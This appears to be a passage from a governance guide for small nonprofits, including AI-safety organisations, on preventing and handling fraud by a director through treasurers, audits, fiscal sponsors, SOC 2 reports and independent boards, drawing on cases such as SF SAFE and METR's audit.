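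SF SAFE's board knew about the school district's allegations. According to KQED's *Arrested SF Nonprofit Chief Also Ran a Richmond Charity* (2024), a board officer said that the police had been unable to substantiate them and that the board would not have hired Worthy if it had seen the district's letter. The board could have asked the district for the letter. Calling a director candidate's former funders and contract partners takes an hour and is probably more useful than a criminal record check.

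Three outside accounting firms recommended closer oversight of Worthy's spending. The board president told investigators that he hadn't known of any wrongdoing, which prosecutors doubt. He may be telling the truth, since a director can receive an accountant's report and never pass it on to the board. A board can avoid doubt about what it knew by having accountants send reports directly to the treasurer and by noting at each meeting which recommendations remain open.

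Mission Local's *We got blindsided* (2024) describes how the staff noticed the irregular pay but couldn't know that payroll taxes had gone unpaid. The treasurer can check this in minutes with a login to the payroll company or the tax authority. Unpaid taxes are an unusually good sign of trouble, because an organization short of cash can often put off paying them for months before anyone outside notices.

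The police department had awarded SF SAFE $5 million over five years and did not routinely check how SF SAFE spent it. The department also had an officer on SF SAFE's board, according to SFist's *SF SAFE scandal gets way bigger with allegations of check forgery* (2024). A funder may assume its board member is watching the money, while the rest of the board assumes the funder is. City auditors later examined nine months of spending under the police grant and found about $80,000 in improper expenses.

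Warnings are easy to pick out after an arrest, but many honest nonprofits also pay a partner late or receive critical letters from accountants. Still, each warning in the table could have been followed up easily, for example by calling the unpaid partner, without harming an honest director.

### Treasurers and bookkeepers

A treasurer is the best regular check on a director, provided the treasurer has direct access to the bank records, isn't the director's friend or employee, and is willing to take a problem to the rest of the board. In a small nonprofit the director often recruits the board, so the treasurer may have joined as a favor to the director. It helps if other board members choose the treasurer, and if the board spends ten minutes of every meeting without the director.

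Board members can steal too. ACFE's study includes 30 frauds by board members, with a median loss of $316,000. In *When Funds Go Missing, What Can You Do?* (Perlman, 2014), a lawyer for nonprofits recalls a case in which a former executive director and a board member conspired to steal $4 million. View-only bank access keeps the treasurer from taking money alone, but it doesn't keep the treasurer from agreeing to ignore someone else's theft. A second board member should therefore repeat the treasurer's review once or twice a year, without announcing the month in advance.

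An outside bookkeeper sees more transactions than the treasurer but is less independent of the director. The director usually hires the bookkeeper, explains unclear payments, and can end the contract. If the director says a payment was for a community meeting, the bookkeeper will normally record it that way. The contract should require the bookkeeper to send the monthly accounts directly to the treasurer, along with a list of every payment that lacked an invoice or a clear purpose.

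### Financial audits

In a financial audit, an independent accountant judges whether an organization's accounts as a whole are fair. Auditors test a sample of transactions and plan their work around errors large enough to mislead a reader. For a nonprofit that spends $3 million a year, that might mean errors of $30,000 or more, so an auditor could properly approve accounts that hide $8,000 spent on a director's rent. As the ACFE figures showed, very few frauds first come to light through an audit.

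The law requires an audit only above a certain size, which varies by place. California requires one from charities with $2 million in annual revenue, the threshold that came up in the debate over auditing the Singularity Institute. New York's threshold is $1 million, so a ten-person organization with a budget of $1.5 million could need an audit there but not in California. US nonprofits that spend $1 million or more of federal grant money in a year also need one. In England and Wales, the threshold was long £1 million of income, but the government has planned to raise it to £1.5 million, so charities near either figure should check the current rule.

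An audit restrains a director most when the board controls it. The board should choose the auditor, meet the auditor without the director, and read the letter in which the auditor lists weaknesses in the controls. It can also pay for extra work on the payments that worry it most. For a few hours' fee, an accountant could examine every reimbursement, card charge and payment to the director in the past year, which would test whether the director has overridden controls better than a general audit would.

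### Fiscal sponsors, funders and insurers

A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and manages money for a smaller project. For a team of three or four, this can be a stronger check than a new board of friends, as long as the sponsor holds the money and the project's leader has to ask its finance staff to make each payment.

The United Council shows how a sponsor can fail as a check. After the city refused to contract with the charity directly in 2009, the charity worked through a sponsor that was supposed to help oversee its finances. Eight years later, the city controller's audit found that the sponsor had "insufficient access" to the charity's financial records. By 2022 the charity had its third sponsor and nearly $28 million in city contracts. Prosecutors say the missing money came from the charity's own accounts, so Westbrook apparently still controlled large sums under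 this arrangement. A sponsor that passes money on in bulk and receives reports afterward provides little more oversight than another funder would.

A sponsor can also lose a project's money. The San Francisco Parks Alliance, which held funds for roughly 80 community groups, closed in June 2025 after spending at least $3.8 million in restricted donations on its own running costs. Even if the groups' leaders were honest, they depended on a director and a board they hadn't chosen. A project should ask a prospective sponsor for its latest audited accounts and find out whether it keeps project money in a separate bank account. If the donor is willing to pay in installments, the project should also avoid leaving years of funding with the sponsor.

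Funders can demand things of a director that staff can't, because a director who refuses may lose the grant. The useful conditions are few and easy to verify: a treasurer with direct bank access, a board with members who have no close tie to the director, and prompt notice of any theft. The funder then has to check that these conditions are met. The city sensibly required a sponsor, but this gave little protection while the sponsor couldn't see the records. When money is meant for a third party, as at SF SAFE, the funder can ask that party whether it arrived. Heavy reporting rules may do less good, since a dishonest director can write false reports, and writing reports takes time away from research.

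Crime insurance repays some stolen money after the event. It prevents nothing directly, although an insurer's application form can prompt a board to adopt a second approval. Policies vary, and a small nonprofit should ask its broker about these points before it buys one:

- whether the policy covers theft by the director, board members, volunteers and contractors, or only by ordinary employees
- how soon the organization has to report a loss, and how far back the cover reaches
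- whether cover ends for a person once the organization learns of an earlier dishonest act
- whether the insurer can refuse to pay if the organization didn't follow the controls it described

The third point could matter for a director with a criminal record. In the late 1990s, before the charity hired her, Westbrook received probation in a theft case involving a San Francisco parking lot. Insurance also pays only up to a limit, and it can't recover a copied model or a developer's secret.

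### What a SOC 2 audit shows

Technology companies use an audit called SOC 2 to check things that financial auditors don't examine, such as who can read an unreleased model's test results. The organization describes a system and the controls that protect it, and an independent auditor gives an opinion on them using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

The audit can be Type 1 or Type 2. In a Type 1 audit, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on one date. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor tests whether they worked over a period, typically several months, according to the software company TrueWatch's account of its own audit. If a policy requires a manager to review everyone's access each quarter, the auditor would ask whether the policy is sensible in a Type 1 audit, and would ask to see last quarter's review in a Type 2 audit.

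METR's 2025 audit was Type 1. The auditor, Insight Assurance, judged that the design of the controls would meet METR's security commitments "if its controls operated effectively." When METR described its security incidents in August 2026, it still mentioned only the Type 1 report.

| Question | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | The platform on which METR runs its model evaluations, with its data stores and the service that passes requests to models | Amazon's hosting services, developers' test environments and nonproduction accounts |
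| Which standard? | Security | The separate criteria for confidentiality, privacy, availability and processing integrity |
| Which people? | Background checks, training, access by role, and removal of leavers | Whether staff followed these rules from month to month |
| What about the leadership? | Independent directors on the board, and a security briefing for the board at least once a year | How well the board questions what it hears |

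The auditor's opinion covers only the security criteria, not the criteria written for confidentiality. This limit is easy to miss because much of METR's work depends on keeping developers' secrets. Many security controls also protect confidentiality, and METR's description of its system mentions codenames, information silos and short data retention.

According to the report, dated December 2025, no significant incident had affected the service since the audit date of August 1. A Type 2 audit of the same platform would probably not have prevented the key theft three months later, because the researcher's server was not part of the platform. The choice of which systems to audit can therefore matter as much as the type of audit.

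A SOC 2 report is also weak evidence that a director is honest. Management describes the system and states its controls, and the auditor warns in its letter that people can circumvent any of them. A developer deciding whether to trust an evaluator with a model should still ask for the report, because it shows that an outside auditor has examined the design of the controls. The developer should then ask where its data would be stored and whether the audit covered that location.

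A full SOC 2 audit is probably too much for most ten-person organizations unless a partner requires it. A security consultant could spend two days testing whether former staff still have access, whether the backups can be restored, and whether an administrator can delete the logs. That would cover part of what a Type 2 audit tests, though a partner may give it less weight than a formal report.

### When the director is the suspect

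A report about the director shouldn't go to anyone who owes the director a job or a favor. The organization should name a second board member to receive reports, so that staff can avoid one who is close to the director. The board should select the outside lawyer. SF SAFE employees told investigators that the organization's attorney paid some of their wages through payment apps, which would have made the attorney awkward to approach.

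Perlman advises a board to investigate before it calls the police, because an early report may accuse an innocent person. The treasurer, a lawyer and a forensic accountant should establish what is missing, and the board should consider limiting the suspect's access to funds before confronting them. When the suspect is the director, the board has to prepare for this in advance:

1. The treasurer downloads statements directly from the bank, without asking staff for them.
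2. The board hires its own lawyer and accountant, and excludes the director from the discussion.
3. The second IT administrator copies the director's email and files, then suspends the account just before the meeting.
4. The board chair takes over the director's power to release payments, so that staff still get paid.
5. Two board members ask the director to explain the payments.

The fourth step works only if the bank already has the chair on record as a possible approver. Adding an approver can take days or weeks, and the bank may ask the existing approvers, including the director, to sign. The organization should add the chair before a problem arises and have the bank alert the treasurer if the chair ever uses that authority.

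Board members may hesitate because they fear blame. Perlman says they are generally not liable for stolen funds if they acted within their duties and weren't grossly negligent. He also remembers a state lawyer who blamed an unpaid treasurer for not finding a fraud sooner. A board member risks much more by ignoring a written warning than by asking a question that turns out to have an innocent answer.

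### Friends, funders and boards in a small field

AI safety is a small field in which funders, researchers and board members often know one another well. The clearest documented example is the $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made in 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. Karnofsky, who had criticized the Singularity Institute in 2012 for its weak internal controls, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

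Nothing in the disclosure suggests that anyone misused the money, and publishing it let outsiders judge the ties. Karnofsky had defended such ties in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving." He argued that a funder looking for important ideas most people overlook will often be close to the few people who work on them. He said that such a funder would miss some of its best grants if it put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest.

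This argument is reasonable for choosing research, where knowing the people helps a funder judge their work, but it is much weaker for financial oversight. Someone can read a bank statement without any view on AI, so an organization gains little from having a friend of the director do it. Disclosing the conflict doesn't replace an independent check, because readers who learn about it still can't see the invoices.

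Overlapping roles became a problem for Effective Ventures, a fiscal sponsor of several effective altruism projects, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. The charity had received money from FTX's philanthropic foundation, where two of the charity's trustees also had roles. Those two withdrew from decisions about FTX after the collapse, and the Charity Commission's inquiry later concluded that the charity's trustees had acted properly to protect it. The case suggests that people with overlapping roles can manage a conflict once it is obvious. It is weaker evidence on whether unconnected trustees would have asked harder questions while the money was arriving.

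Withdrawing from a decision also works only if enough other members remain to make it. If a five-member board includes a funder's employee, the director's housemate and a researcher's partner, a dispute about the director's spending may leave only two members to decide. A board of five should have at least three members with no family, household, romantic or financial tie to the director or to one another.

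Evaluators face a further conflict because they depend on the companies they assess. METR, for example, has used free model credits from a developer and let several AI companies read its account of the 2026 incidents before publication. The companies had a fair reason to check for their own confidential information, but METR's independent directors could ask to see every change a developer requests to a draft and the reason for accepting it.

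There seems to be no study of whether AI safety organizations with close social ties suffer more losses than others. The allegations at Stop AI show that open conflict can also break out in a small group, and that a colleague may refuse a co-founder's demand for money. Close colleagues may notice changes in one another that a distant treasurer would miss, but they may also explain those changes away or decide that protecting the cause means keeping quiet.

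The easiest improvement is to recruit the treasurer from outside the field. A retired accountant or the finance manager of a local charity can do the job in a couple of hours a month, and doesn't need the director's goodwill to find work or funding. Finding an independent reviewer for restricted research is harder, because the reviewer has to understand the work. Two organizations with different funders could lend each other a senior researcher for this, provided any developer whose secrets are involved agrees in writing.
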